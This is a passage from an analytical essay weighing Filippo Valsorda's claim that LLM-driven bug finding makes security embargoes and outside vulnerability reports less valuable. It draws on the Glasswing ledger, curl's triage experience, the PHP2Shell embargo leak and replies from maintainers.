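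Other people had reached similar conclusions a little earlier. In May 2026, a contributor to an Openwall mailing list proposed giving up embargoes for flaws found with an LLM, on the assumption that other people can easily find them too (Openwall, 2026). A reply listed the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, as apparently agreeing. The same month, Open Source Security declared that "the age of security embargoes is over", partly because so many people now use open source software that a project can't tell whom to warn in advance.

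### Skill and access

The evidence on LLMs' skill at finding vulnerabilities mostly supports Valsorda. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

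Some of that increase may have come from more searching, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Strong earlier models would support Valsorda's argument more than a sudden leap by Mythos would, because far more people could use the earlier models.

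How LLMs compare with "almost any" researcher is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a rise in model scores on a test called CyberGym, from under 20% to over 85% in less than two years. But according to Epoch AI, the models start with a description of each flaw and have to make the program crash, which is a different task from finding the flaw.

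Valsorda himself qualified the premise about access, and his prediction about open models proved fairly accurate. At the end of August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, still couldn't get frontier models without security guardrails to use on his own code. *Security scanning my own code with Scrutineer and local coding models* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how he instead ran an open model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on his own Mac, and a tool called Scrutineer used it to search his projects in stages. The model was so slow that he allowed eight hours per scan and left it running overnight, but he called Scrutineer "worryingly good at finding lots of bugs".

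This shows that a maintainer can find bugs without anybody's permission, and an attacker could do the same. It doesn't show that the open model had caught up with the restricted ones, and Claude had done the initial triage of the first project before Madhavapeddy switched models. He deliberately published a harmless example, a debugging option that stayed on even if the user set it to 0.

Maintainers have since gained another route. In October, Anthropic began offering open source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

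### Triage

Anthropic's experience is the clearest support for Valsorda's claim about triage. In six months its models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

There is another queue after that one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, the total had reached 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349:

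| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. But even several times as many fixes would leave thousands of reports waiting.

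Those reports may be waiting for triage or for a fix, and the ledger's totals don't distinguish between them. Valsorda's conclusion covers both triage and fixing, but LLMs seem less able to help with fixing. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known line of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which is a good reason to keep writing fixes oneself, as Valsorda does.

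curl shows why triage is slow. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck. He had therefore rejected about three quarters of those he had decided on, while Anthropic put its overall rate of correct findings at 94.2%. curl is an unusually hard target because people have searched it so thoroughly, so other projects may see a better rate.

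Part of the difficulty is that a program can behave strangely without being vulnerable. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg writes that people often report behaviour that curl's documentation already describes or warns about. Valsorda could check Claude Code's diagnosis of the ML-DSA bugs against a failing test, but no test can decide whether strange, documented behaviour counts as a security flaw.

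Stenberg doesn't much care whether a person or an AI found the flaw. He wants the report to open with a short explanation written by a human, since a reporter who can't write one doesn't understand the flaw well enough. He also asks reporters to include a script that triggers the flaw, the affected versions and, if possible, a patch, and to stay available for questions. Even a patch that gets 80% of the way to a fix is useful to him.

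This advice partly answers Valsorda's claim that strangers can't help with triage. Maintainers can run a script safely and see what happens without trusting whoever wrote it. They still have to decide how much the result matters, but a good report can save them the first step of triage. A bad report adds work, and Larson complains in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* that AI has made reports so long that maintainers need more time to judge them, whether or not the flaw is real.

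### Secrecy

Two critical flaws in PHP tested the last premise in October 2026. More than 70% of websites use this programming language by some estimates, and the flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security firm Calif told PHP's developers about them on 11 August. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Wiz used two LLMs, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the first flaw on 19 August, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes. Since four teams found the same flaws, an attacker with an LLM plausibly could too.

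The ledger also supports this, since the number of duplicates in it rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

But the PHP embargo held for almost ten weeks, and human mistakes and decisions did much to end it. Rumours reached social media on 19 October. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it before the agreed time. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploits justified the early release, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold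 up.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the rumours started. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix. The attacker could have found the flaw independently, as Valsorda's argument would predict, or heard about it privately. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the other early evidence, a suspicious request that reached its decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix, after the rumours had started.

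The PHP case therefore supports Valsorda's claim that attackers can find such flaws themselves, but it also shows that secrecy was still useful. PHP's developers had weeks to prepare a fix, and the PHP Foundation believes the leaked video sped up work on exploits. A leak can only do that if some attackers didn't already have the information. In late October, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and by December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

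Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that embargoes have become easier to break by accident. After he shared a patch for discussion, his website received probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes (Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him saying that his own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of what it was about. Projects that keep embargoes may need to shorten them and tell fewer people about the flaw.

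### Replies to the post

One Hacker News commenter rejected the main premise, arguing that finding a critical, exploitable flaw has exactly the same consequences as it did before LLMs, and that there are just more such flaws for now. Valsorda doesn't respond to this comment in his post. The commenter is right about the danger to users, but Valsorda's argument is about how much one more report adds when the maintainers could have run the same search. That argument is much weaker for a project that hasn't run the search.

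A report can also matter when the maintainers already know about the bug, as with the PHP flaws. An audit had raised one of the two in 2024, but the developers knew of no way to use it to run code, and work on a fix kept stalling. According to Greig, the August reports made the full impact clear, and fixing the problem became the security team's top priority.

Frederik Braun argued on the discussion site Lobsters that some reports are still special, and that projects should publish threat models, descriptions of the attacks they try to prevent, so that researchers know what a great report has to prove. Valsorda agreed that extremely severe flaws and reports from highly trusted people need their own process. He suggested that security teams may have to get good at quickly sorting reports into special and not special. This is a significant concession, because somebody has to look at every report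 to sort them, and a project that closes its inbox would miss the special ones.

William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, mostly supported Valsorda. He wrote on Hacker News that many reports describe genuine defects whose effect on a typical user is unclear, and that the volume has made him much less inclined to use coordinated disclosure. Valsorda took this as confirmation that "most reports are real", which is slightly stronger than Woodruff's "many". The proportion of real reports also varies between projects. Another commenter, who has run a disclosure programme for over a decade, said reports had risen from perhaps five a month to five a day, and that the new ones were well written but of extremely poor quality. That programme now requires a video of the exploit.

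Woodruff also saw an advantage in being able to ban people who send him rubbish and wait for someone with a better LLM to report the same flaw properly. Valsorda marvelled at this, because maintainers couldn't have banned researchers so freely a year earlier. He had never found a clean solution for people who reported vulnerabilities while breaking a project's code of conduct, since ignoring their reports could harm users. Deciding to ban them is easier if somebody else will soon find the same flaw.

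Juho Forsén, one of the most prolific reporters of Go security flaws, wanted maintainers to invest more in relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda replied that, in retrospect, this would certainly have been worth it with Forsén. But he doubted that it would be worthwhile often enough, and compared it to training new contributors who might leave in a month or two. Valsorda's argument is still compatible with the proposal, since he thinks trusted researchers are the only outsiders who can help much with triage.

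Avery Pennarun, a co-founder of Geomys's client Tailscale, questioned whether the change would last. He argued on Bluesky that the only stable outcome is for developers to release fewer vulnerabilities, after which finding one will be hard again, so it might be a mistake to redesign everything around the present flood. In March, rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, had similarly argued in a discussion of the Linux kernel that the surge could be the clearing of a long backlog, provided that developers also use AI to check new code before they accept it. Valsorda's suggestion about continuous integration would help them do that.

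Valsorda answered that the current situation will last at least as long as models keep getting better, and that he has no idea what the profession will look like afterwards. He describes the post as more of a current observation than a long-term prediction, and he wasn't speaking for the Go Security team. The growth in Anthropic's findings hasn't slowed yet. The total rose by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, though that also depends on how much code the company scans. curl may be closer to the future Pennarun expects, since the six flaws Stenberg had confirmed from Anthropic's latest reports were all low severity.
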